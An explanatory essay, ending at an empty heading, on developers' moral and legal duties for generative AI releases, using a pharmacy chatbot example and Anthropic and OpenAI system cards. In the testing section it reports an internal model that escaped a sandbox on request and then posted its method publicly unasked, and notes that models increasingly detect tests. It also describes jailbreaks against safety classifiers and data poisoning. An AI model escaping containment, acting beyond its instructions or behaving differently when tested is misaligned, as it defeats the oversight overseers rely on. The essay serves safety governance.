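# Responsibilities of AI developers for the safety of released generative systems

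## What happens when a generative AI system is released, and who takes part?

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, sound, code or actions in response to a request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, says that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. Hardly any of those people can inspect the system they use, so they rely on the company behind it to test it, hold it back if it is dangerous, tell them about its faults and act when it does harm. The extent of the company's ethical and legal duty to do these things depends on how the system is made and who can still change it after release.

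A developer is the company that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. A deployer is a company or public body that builds the model into a product or service and offers it to others. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but the roles can also be split between organisations. A pharmacy chain, for example, might want a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and medicines. It could not afford to train a leading model from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would pay to use another company's model.

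### From raw data to a working chatbot

Long before the pharmacy signs a contract, the developer collects data. It gathers a vast number of examples from across the internet and buys more from data vendors, firms that supply text, images or human judgements to order. Staff and software remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. The remaining data will include package leaflets and pharmacology textbooks, but also forum posts with strong opinions about painkillers. The data may change without anyone at the developer noticing. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a vendor can change how it cleans its data, and that the change enters the training set unless the developer has recorded the state of the source. Someone may also plant harmful examples on purpose, which is called data poisoning.

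The AI supply chain is everything a developer takes in from outside to make a system: data, vendors, software packages, other firms' models and hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus traced 48 common open-source AI projects and found that they depend on 11,508 software packages.

The next step is pretraining, in which the developer feeds the data through a neural network. The network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is set by an adjustable number called a weight. A language model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of a text. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any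 text but does not reliably answer questions, let alone answer them carefully.

Post-training shapes how the model tends to respond. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to sample questions. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on scores from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks of whether the answer is right. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure intended to reduce the chance or severity of harm. Raters' preferences also affect the model's answers. If raters favour confident answers, the pharmacy's customers will get fewer caveats than a pharmacist would have given them.

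At this point the developer has a model, which is a trained set of weights. People use a system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. The pharmacy builds its own system around the model it rents. It writes standing instructions telling the model to discuss only the pharmacy's shops and medicines and to send anything urgent to a pharmacist. It also attaches its library of leaflets, so that the model receives relevant passages with each question, and filters the replies. Another deployer could rent the same model, write careless instructions and end up with a far less safe product.

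Testing happens at all these stages. Developers alternate rounds of post-training with tests until the results meet their specification, and before release they look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that such tests have become harder to trust, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. The developer's testing is also limited to its model, and perhaps its own chat product, and only the pharmacy can test the chatbot with the pharmacy's leaflets in it.

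After releasing the model, the developer monitors how people use it, fine-tunes it to correct newly discovered faults, and connects it to more up-to-date sources of information, without repeating the pretraining.

### Forms of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged developers' release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. More open releases let outsiders study and alter more of the system, but give the developer less control over what they do with it.

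Only the developer can access a fully closed system, and outsiders may not know it exists. One publicly known example is the experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard in 2025. Bengio and colleagues still described it as unreleased in February 2026.

In a gradual or staged release, the developer gives more users access in steps and decides at each step whether to continue. OpenAI published four successive sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. Google now does this in weeks. On 30 September, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google had first given the model to a small group of testers focused on cyber defence. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses and consumers.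 The successor, Carbon, also went first to selected cybersecurity experts and then to trusted partners, according to the Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Staged release works only while the developer controls the weights. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Hosted access lets people reach the model through the developer's own app or website, where they can do little except type and read. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software, such as the pharmacy's chatbot, send requests to the model, and sometimes lets those companies fine-tune it. The developer can log the traffic, limit its volume and cut a customer off. OpenAI offers the two current models described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* both ways, through its own products and its API.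 The term hosted release covers both kinds of access because the developer keeps the weights in either case.

People can copy a downloadable model's weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. If anyone may do this, the release is called open-weight. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released models of this kind for businesses in October 2026 (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*). Developers cannot track what happens to the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. However, permission to download a model does not make it practical to use. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 would require processors costing at least $200,000, not including servers.

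Fully open release adds the training data, code and documentation, so that others can retrace how the developer made the model. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM released its six K2 Horizon models this way in September 2026, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. On 30 November the American research institute Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of five small models, with copies saved throughout training so that researchers can follow how abilities develop. Such releases are uncommon. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none gave the complete account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

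A developer can offer the same model at several levels of access. Stability AI, for example, ran Stable Diffusion behind a web application called DreamStudio and also offered the model for download, as *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes. Asking what a given person can do with a model is therefore more useful than asking whether it is "open".

### Who can see what, and who can change it

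If the pharmacy had preferred a downloadable model, it would probably have gotten one from a model hub, a website that stores and distributes models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, holds 2.5 million public models, according to Tech.eu. The person at risk may not be the customer who uses the chatbot. If she asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, her father is a bystander who never used the system but could be harmed by its answer.

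| Actor | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | The data it supplies, seldom what the developer does with it | That data, up to delivery |
| Developer | Training data, weights, test results and, within its privacy terms, traffic through its API | The model, its built-in safeguards, and who has access |
| Model hub (if the pharmacy downloads a model) | The files and how often people fetch them | Whether the files stay up; it cannot recall copies |
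| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Its instructions, its leaflets and its customers' conversations | Instructions, filters, choice of model, and whether the chatbot stays online |
| User (the customer) | The answers on her screen | Her own questions, and whether she acts on the reply |
| Bystander (her father) | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

The party that learns of a fault often lacks the power to fix it. If the chatbot wrongly tells the woman that the two drugs are safe to take together, when the combination can cause serious bleeding, she will complain to the pharmacy. The pharmacy can tighten its instructions to the chatbot but can't change the model's weights. The developer could retrain the model but may never hear of the case.

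This gap also exists in practice. Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) compared the policies of six large developers. Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, sent users' reports of bad answers only to Snapchat. OpenAI did not require deployers to pass such reports on, and users who wanted to tell OpenAI directly had to search its website for a form. All six developers offered filters and similar tools, but deployers could generally leave them off. Only Microsoft required deployers to get its approval before weakening its monitoring. Individual companies may have tightened their policies since then, but the gap arose because developers sell to deployers and may have no dealings with the public, and that has not changed.

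### How these systems differ from ordinary products

The pharmacy already owns software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. A programmer wrote each of its rules, so when a warning fails to appear, someone can find the rule and correct it. The chatbot has no such rules because it learned its behaviour from examples. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish written artifacts, whose behaviour one can work out by reading them, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour one cannot infer from inspection alone. A developer that learns of the ibuprofen answer can retrain the model or add a filter, but it then has to test whether the error is gone for every phrasing a customer might use, and whether the fix has caused another error.

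The uses of a generative system are also open-ended, whereas a kettle's maker can list most of what people will do with a kettle. Solaiman observes that people can adapt one language model to correct grammar and translate, or to write phishing messages and spam, and that they are still discovering new uses and misuses. Customers can ask the pharmacy's chatbot for help with a tax return, or with getting back at a neighbour. The pharmacy's instructions will make the chatbot refuse some of these requests. The Center for American Progress suggests that deployers replace free text with fixed menus where they can, which would narrow the range of uses considerably but also remove much of what makes a chatbot useful.

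A developer can change a hosted system overnight. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that on 18 November 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Neon, which replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Argon had been open to the public for five weeks. A developer can also alter a model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. One narrow test is poor evidence that a model has become worse overall, but it matters to a deployer who relied on that task. A pharmacy that checked its chatbot in October may be running a different model by Christmas. Some developers let API customers stay on a dated version until the developer retires it. An organisation that runs a downloaded copy on its own hardware can keep the same version for as long as it likes, as Solaiman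 and colleagues note. However, it misses the repairs that the developer of a hosted model can make for every user at once.

### Duty, law and pledge

People who say that a developer is "responsible" for the ibuprofen answer may mean several things. A moral duty is what the company owes people because of what its conduct can do to them, whether or not a law or promise requires it. A legal duty is a requirement that a statute, regulation or court decision imposes and that public authorities or courts can enforce. A voluntary pledge is a public commitment the company chooses to make, such as a promise to run certain tests before each release.

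The three overlap, but a company can satisfy one and fail another. It might break no law and keep every pledge, and still wrong the father by renting out a model it knew to be unreliable about medicines. Much of risk management currently depends on pledges. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. There is less agreement on the moral question than the confident tone of the pledges might suggest. In a survey of language technology researchers cited by Solaiman, about half thought that developers who release a system should bear ethical responsibility when others misuse it.

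## Why would a developer be responsible for what others do with its system?

When someone uses a tool to do harm, people usually blame the user, not the toolmaker. If a developer owes something to a fraudster's victims, or to the customers of a pharmacy that rents its model, there must be a further reason. Writers on ethics and law offer at least five such reasons, which start from different premises and so support different duties.

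### Grounds for a duty

The most obvious reason is that the developer controls the system's design. It chooses the training data, the answers it rewards, the requests the model should refuse and the customers it admits, and these choices make some harms more likely and others less likely. People are responsible for choices they could have made differently, so the developer is responsible for these, even when someone else types the request. It isn't responsible for every output, because it controls a model's tendencies far better than any single reply.

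Someone who knows of a danger that the people exposed to it cannot discover should warn them or remove it. A developer has test results that its users lack. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes the same imbalance in copyright, where authors generally cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. The paper also draws on a distinction between three kinds of opacity: a company may hide how its system works, outsiders may lack the expertise to understand it, or nobody, including the developer, may know how it works. Disclosure solves the first problem, and explanation helps with the second. In the third case the developer has no knowledge to share, so its duty would be to investigate before it sells the system.

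A developer can expect harm without knowing of any particular fault. The argument from foreseeability rests on the premise that people should take precautions against harm that a competent person in their position would expect. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political philosopher Thompson (2017) adds that they need not foresee the exact event. Executives who give a drilling crew strong incentives to finish fast need not predict which procedure the crew will skip, as long as they should have known such lapses were likely. Similarly, a developer can expect that some customers will ask about drug combinations and that the model will get some of them wrong. But Thompson was writing about executives and the staff they direct, whereas users are strangers to the developer. Foreseeability alone is also not enough to make a developer responsible, since every maker of kitchen knives can foresee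 stabbings.

The argument from profit is that whoever gains from a risky activity should, in fairness, bear its losses rather than leave them to people who gained nothing. On this view, developers should bear the cost of the resulting injuries because they charge for access. But users gain too, often more than the developer does. And if profit were the only reason for responsibility, a developer that gave its model away would owe nothing to the people it injured.

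In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the economic argument that a loss should fall on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Suppose that 1,000 pharmacies rent a model, and that each would have to spend £5,000 to find and block its dangerous answers about blood thinners, for a total of £5 million. If the developer could correct the model once for £200,000, the loss should fall on the developer. A pharmacy should bear the loss if the fault lay in its own outdated leaflet. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) similarly recommends strict liability, meaning compensation without proof of fault, for those best placed to prevent harm. On this argument, a developer may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong.

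### A fraudster, a widower and a bystander

Suppose a man uses the developer's chat app to write messages in a pharmacy's name asking customers for their card details. He chose the fraud and concealed it, so the arguments for holding the developer responsible based on control and knowledge are weak. He could prevent the fraud most easily, by stopping, but he won't. Among the parties willing to prevent it, the developer may be the only one who can see hundreds of near-identical messages coming from one account. Because such misuse is foreseeable and easy for the developer to hinder, there is support for a duty to make it harder and to act on signs of it. This does not mean the developer committed fraud, and its contribution is slight if the man could have written the same message himself in five minutes.

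A developer may also be responsible when the user intends no harm and breaks no rule, as when a widower asks a pharmacy's chatbot about sleeping tablets and ends up talking to it every night. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions, even when they know it didn't. Conversational interfaces and apparent memory strengthen this impression, which can lead to misplaced trust and emotional reliance. If the chatbot agrees with the widower that he no longer needs his heart tablets, all five grounds for responsibility apply. The developer shaped the chatbot's agreeable manner, can study its effects across many users, and can change it far more easily than he can notice its effect on him. If the developer earns more the longer he talks, it profits from the dependence that endangers him.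 It can also foresee users like him, since if only one in 10,000 of the 700 million weekly users were in a similar state, there would be 70,000 of them.

The bystander is the father on blood thinners. A warning on his daughter's screen may never reach him, so a duty only to warn the user does little to protect him. He agreed to nothing and gained nothing, which makes the argument from profit strongest in his case, and he had no way to avoid the harm. Control is harder to assign because the developer determined how reliable the model is on medicines, the pharmacy supplied the leaflets and put the chatbot in front of patients, and the daughter passed on the answer.

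### Many hands

Thompson calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, found that machine learning has raised all four barriers. The wrong answer about ibuprofen might come from a forum post in the training data, from raters who liked confident replies, from an engineer who chose the wrong tests, or from a leaflet. Hundreds of people may have shaped the model before anyone at the pharmacy touched it. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical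 problem.

Thompson judges each person separately, asking whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they could have done otherwise. Ignorance excuses only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. He also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Developers use this excuse when they say a rival will release an equally dangerous model if they hold theirs back. The rival can say the same about them, so the excuse would clear everyone. Thompson counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other sufficient act were present. Competition may still affect whether a release is wise, since holding back alone might protect nobody, but a developer that releases the model remains responsible for the release.

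Thompson concedes that this method has limits, because the harm from a disaster can exceed all the individual faults put together. He therefore wants organisations to name people in advance who will watch for structural defects and correct them. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the best information often comes from friendly colleagues. At the developer and the pharmacy, this would mean someone with the authority to act on error reports and make sure they pass between the two companies. If the daughter's complaint then got lost, that person would have to answer for the lack of a channel for it, even if nobody was to blame for the original reply.

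Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which no contributor is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The father's case looks like fragmented responsibility, because the developer is responsible for selling a model that is unreliable on medicines, and the pharmacy for offering it to patients without a check.

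### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines create gaps in responsibility. He holds that people are responsible only for what they sufficiently control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is therefore responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns in use, however, may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and loses money. Nobody gave a wrong command, and the maker could not have foreseen the delay. Matthias concludes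 that it would be unjust to hold either party responsible, but that society will not give up such machines.

Much of the answer is in a footnote to the same article, where Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he treats this as a separate issue. For generative AI, it is the main issue. A developer cannot predict each reply, but it decides to sell a system whose replies are unpredictable, and it chooses the customers and the safeguards. It can be responsible for harm it could not specifically foresee, just as a drunk driver is responsible even though he could not have known whom he would hit.

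Matthias rejects an appeal to statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that the next one will. That is true, but people still choose to accept a known error rate. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. Its engineers may excuse each missed tumour as falling within the expected error, but they chose to use a detector with that margin. Matthias's most difficult cases also involve machines that keep learning while they run. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so the developer can at least test the version it sells.

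Part of the gap remains, because an unusual phrasing may still produce a lethal reply even if the developer tests carefully and warns clearly and the pharmacy checks the answers. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but someone can still owe the family an explanation, a repair and compensation. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as an obligation to explain oneself to others who can question, judge and sometimes punish. A company can have that obligation because of its position or resources, even if it did not directly cause the harm.

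Masley rejects this worry altogether in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He argues that a company whose chatbot harms people is easier to identify and pressure than a crowd of anonymous people online, and that its product is easier to correct. He has a point about harms that make the news, but his argument is less reassuring in the father's case, where the doctors may treat the bleeding without ever learning that a chatbot was involved.

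### Objections

Many engineers and users hold that a general-purpose tool is the user's responsibility, which is a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything but a weaker one for exempting them completely. The maker of a word processor doesn't read its customers' letters, and few customers would want it to. If toolmakers had to police every use, nobody would make versatile tools, and honest users would be watched because of a few criminals. But in Matthias's account of the manual, responsibility passes to the operator because the maker has told her what the machine will do. No developer can list for the pharmacy everything a chatbot will do, so much less responsibility passes with the sale. A model can also do a fraudster's writing for him, which a word processor can't.

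Others object that adults may take risks, such as climbing mountains or drinking, and that a chatbot treats them like children when it refuses to answer frank questions about drugs or fasting. This objection should limit what developers do in the name of safety. Klenk points out that influencing people for their own good can still be manipulative if it bypasses their reasoning, so a developer shouldn't covertly steer users towards healthier lives. But consent depends on knowing roughly what the risk is, and the widower doesn't know that the chatbot tends to agree with him. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so the daughter may risk relying on the answer for herself but not for her father.

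A third group of critics worries about the harm strict duties could do. Large firms can afford safety teams and lawyers that would bankrupt a start-up, so rules meant to restrain them may protect them from competition. Delay also hurts people. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, where the alternative may be no diagnosis. A developer that waits until its system is nearly perfect should consider the patients who go undiagnosed in the meantime.

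The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a sensible compromise on company size. The responsibility applies to every firm, but how a firm meets it depends on its size and the severity of the harm. A small company can have simpler procedures, unless its product could do grave damage. The point about delay is harder to answer, because nobody can say in general how many lives a month of testing saves or loses. But it supports release only if the developer has evidence that the system does more good than harm, which takes some testing to get. The makers of the cancer program considered this when they designed it to err towards false alarms, because a missed cancer is worse.

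### How to divide responsibility

Blaming a user for misusing a system doesn't reduce the developer's blame. A fraudster is fully to blame for his fraud, but his guilt doesn't excuse a developer that ignored six months of complaints about his account. People often argue as if responsibility were a fixed quantity, so that any share given to the user reduces the developer's. That is true only of the money owed. If a pharmacy and a developer have to cover a patient's treatment, which costs £20,000, every pound the pharmacy pays is a pound the developer doesn't.

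A better approach is to ask what each party could control and know. The developer should make the model reasonably reliable and tell deployers where it fails. The pharmacy should decide whether patients should use such a model at all, test it on the pharmacy's own leaflets, and give customers a way to reach a pharmacist. The daughter should describe her father's medicines honestly and heed a clear warning. Some of these duties should overlap, because nobody will check for mistakes about medicines if the developer and the pharmacy each assume the other is doing it.

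The user's share of responsibility depends on what the companies led her to expect. A pharmacy that calls its chatbot a digital pharmacist has little basis for blaming a customer who trusted it. Cooper and colleagues describe firms that treat "the human user as scapegoat" by alleging misuse when the interface was unclear or the advertising misleading, citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

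Contracts can shift some of this responsibility between the two companies. The pharmacy may promise to test the chatbot, but the developer still has to consider whether the pharmacy is able to test it and is doing so. The pharmacy may also promise to reimburse the developer if a customer sues, which determines which company ends up paying. Neither promise changes what the two companies owe the father, who signed nothing and whose claim rests on the danger they exposed him to.

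Usage policies have a similar limit. A rule against using the model for medical advice gives deployers useful guidance and gives the developer grounds to cut off those who break it. But if the developer can see that thousands of people ask for medical advice anyway, the harm is as foreseeable as it would be without the rule, and the rule mainly lets the developer blame someone else. Cooper and colleagues trace such disclaimers back to the licences on boxed software, and argue that a company that escapes liability is still morally responsible.

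### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the most fully developed standard for dividing responsibility between firms. They create no new legal obligations, but under them every company should respect human rights even where national law requires less. A company may cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business relationship without contributing. Ruggie (2016), who drafted the principles, stressed that each situation carries a different responsibility.

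| Company's involvement | What it should do about the harm | Must it help to put the harm right? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | Stop or prevent it | Yes |
| Contributes to it | End its own contribution and use its leverage to reduce what remains | Yes |
| Is directly linked to it | Seek to prevent or reduce it, using or building leverage, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | No, though it may choose to |

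Leverage is the ability to change someone else's harmful practices. A developer has leverage over the pharmacy as long as it can set conditions or withdraw access. The principles also call for human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses the harms it might cause or contribute to, acts on what it finds, tracks the results and reports them. The company should consult the people it might affect, and deal first with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, which covers risks to the company, this process has to cover risks to people like the father.

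The UN has since applied the approach to AI. Its B-Tech project, which began in 2019, produced a taxonomy with ten categories of real-world risk examples, according to the United Nations' *Human rights based principles for AI governance and business* (2024). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the project's work on generative AI covers suppliers, the companies that build systems, and those that use or operate them.

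Applying the categories takes judgement. A developer that trained its chatbot to be agreeable has at least contributed to the widower's harm. With the fraudster, a developer that took reasonable precautions is probably only linked to the fraud, but one that left out an obvious safeguard may have contributed, because the principles count omissions as well as actions. Similarly, in the father's case, the developer's position is much worse if it knew that the model was unreliable on blood thinners and didn't tell the pharmacy. Companies largely classify themselves, which is the weak point. A company that is merely linked to a harm need not help to repair it, so a developer has a strong incentive to describe its involvement that way. The people who could challenge the description seldom have the test results and logs they would need.

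## What should a developer establish before release, and when should it hold a system back?

A developer's duties begin with testing, because it can't act on a fault it doesn't know about. If it finds that its model gives unreliable answers about blood thinners, for example, it can fix the fault, warn a pharmacy that wants to buy the model, or refuse to sell it. The test results should inform the developer's decision about who, if anyone, gets the system.

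In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two such decisions at length in system cards, the documents in which developers report a release's tests, known risks and safeguards. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared in June.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers look for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Anthropic does much of this testing with a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do and an attacker may later find a way past them.

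Automated quizzes about virology are easy to run, but making a weapon also takes planning and the ability to recover from failed steps. Anthropic therefore gives people a long task and examines how much the model helps them. In one harmless exercise with Mythos 5, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three pairs included specialists in plant disease, yet two of the other three outperformed all of them. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was tiny, and no pair worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate. Still, the result suggests that the model can replace some scarce expertise, which Anthropic regards as the main barrier to new biological weapons.

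Tests also become less informative once a model can solve every problem in them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking exercises that Anthropic took from a public benchmark, in every one of ten attempts, so Anthropic could learn only the minimum level of the model's ability. Anthropic has turned to real software instead. Given known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these aren't success rates against a real user's computer. Where no good test exists, Anthropic relies partly on its own staff's impressions, which it admits are subjective.

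### Testing for ordinary harms

Few users want to make a weapon, but many ask about drugs, diets or suicide. Anthropic sent its models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how many responses did not help with the harm. It also sent harmless questions on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would pass the first test. Fable 5 responded safely to 96.94% of the harmful requests through the API and to 98.51% in Anthropic's chat app. It refused fewer than 1 in 200 of the harmless questions in each setting.

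Mythos 5 failed on 3.06% of harmful requests through the API and 1.49% in Anthropic's app, which has its own standing instructions. The model had also become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the app's instructions, and left fixing the model itself to future releases. A deployer that rents the model through the API, such as the pharmacy, doesn't get that fix unless it writes similar instructions, so the developer should at least give it the wording.

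Testing with single questions would never reveal the danger to the widower, whose dependence grew over many nights. To test longer exchanges, Anthropic has another Claude model play a user who steers the conversation towards harm, and its policy experts review transcripts. But this only tests behaviour within one conversation, not over a month of them.

Anthropic limits its app to adults. Its model Fable 5 responded safely to every harmful request in the child-safety test, though Anthropic saw room for improvement in some areas of child safety. OpenAI allows younger users, and its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes more consistent age-appropriate limits for under-18s than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is progress, but it doesn't show that the new model is good enough for a 13-year-old.

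Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for assessing and managing risk, covers only catastrophic risks. The RSP would not require Anthropic to withhold a model for giving bad advice about suicide, however much it gave. This is a serious gap, because a small rise in the failure rate of a widely used system can hurt many people. Before testing, a developer should decide how much worse than its predecessor a new model may be at handling subjects such as suicide.

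### Trying to break the safeguards

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. With Fable 5, the main targets were its cyber classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden. One classifier screens signals inside the model while it works and passes suspicious traffic to a second, which helps determine whether to block it. When a request is blocked, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead in most of Anthropic's products. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden tasks.

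In a public competition, contestants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, and only two that worked on particular tasks. But unlike real attackers, they couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. Together, the results suggest that the safeguards will stop casual attackers but only delay skilled ones. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

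AISI was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic released it, and described its results as interim findings from a compressed period. Outside evaluators are useful because they have less reason than the developer to want a system to pass. But they depend on the developer for access and time, and if the launch date is fixed, they can only report what they have found by then.

### Thresholds and sign-off

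A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or withhold release. The developer sets it in advance so that having a finished model and a launch date doesn't sway the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal alone.

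Whether a model crosses a safety threshold depends on how the developer words it, and the wording can change. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Under the April wording, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" people make and use such weapons. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, and said it would probably revise the text. By June, a model had to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project needs. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this but could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced groups.

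Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the threshold as worded in April. Anthropic said at the time that it meant a higher level, and it added new biology safeguards to Fable 5 anyway, so it didn't reword the threshold simply to keep a model below it. Even so, a threshold is a weak commitment if the company that set it can reword it between releases.

The company also makes the final judgement itself. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the model changes the company's risk assessment. This is close to Thompson's proposal that organisations name someone to watch for defects. The officer has the inside knowledge Thompson wanted, but works for the company that is waiting to release the model.

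A developer should sign off on a model before staff use it, not only before customers do. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so. A tester asked one early version in internal use to escape from a closed test computer and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

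### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It explains why the test results show this, which a list of passed tests leaves the reader to work out. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. The developer of a generative model may argue that the model can't do serious harm, that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that it could do harm but reliably won't.

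Anthropic's evidence on Fable 5 and hacking could be rearranged into a safety case. The main claim would be that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which they can already use. That depends on four further claims:

1. The classifiers notice attacks on software. In one benchmark they flagged 407 of 410 attempts.
2. A flagged request gets an answer from Opus 4.8 or no answer at all.
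3. Attackers can't get past the classifiers at a reasonable cost. The public competition supports this, and AISI's jailbreak counts against it.
4. Nobody gets the model without its classifiers. Anthropic concedes that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of doing so, for instance by stealing the weights.

Setting out the evidence this way raises questions that the scores alone do not. The classifiers flagged those 407 attempts after an average of 27 exchanges, so a critic would ask how much useful work the model had done by then. If the third claim fails for skilled attackers, the developer can defend only the narrower conclusion that Fable 5 adds little for unskilled ones. Likewise, in the pharmacy case, a high score on a medical benchmark is evidence that a model knows pharmacology, but not that a daughter who forgets to mention half of her father's medicines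 will get a safe answer.

A safety case can become a formality. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already announced a launch may be tempted to make the same assumption about its system, so someone with no stake in the launch should try to refute the safety case.

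If a developer can't make a convincing case for giving its intended users access to a system, it should hold the system back from them. It may still be able to make the case for a smaller group, or with some functions switched off, so it usually has options between releasing the system to everyone and releasing it to nobody.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

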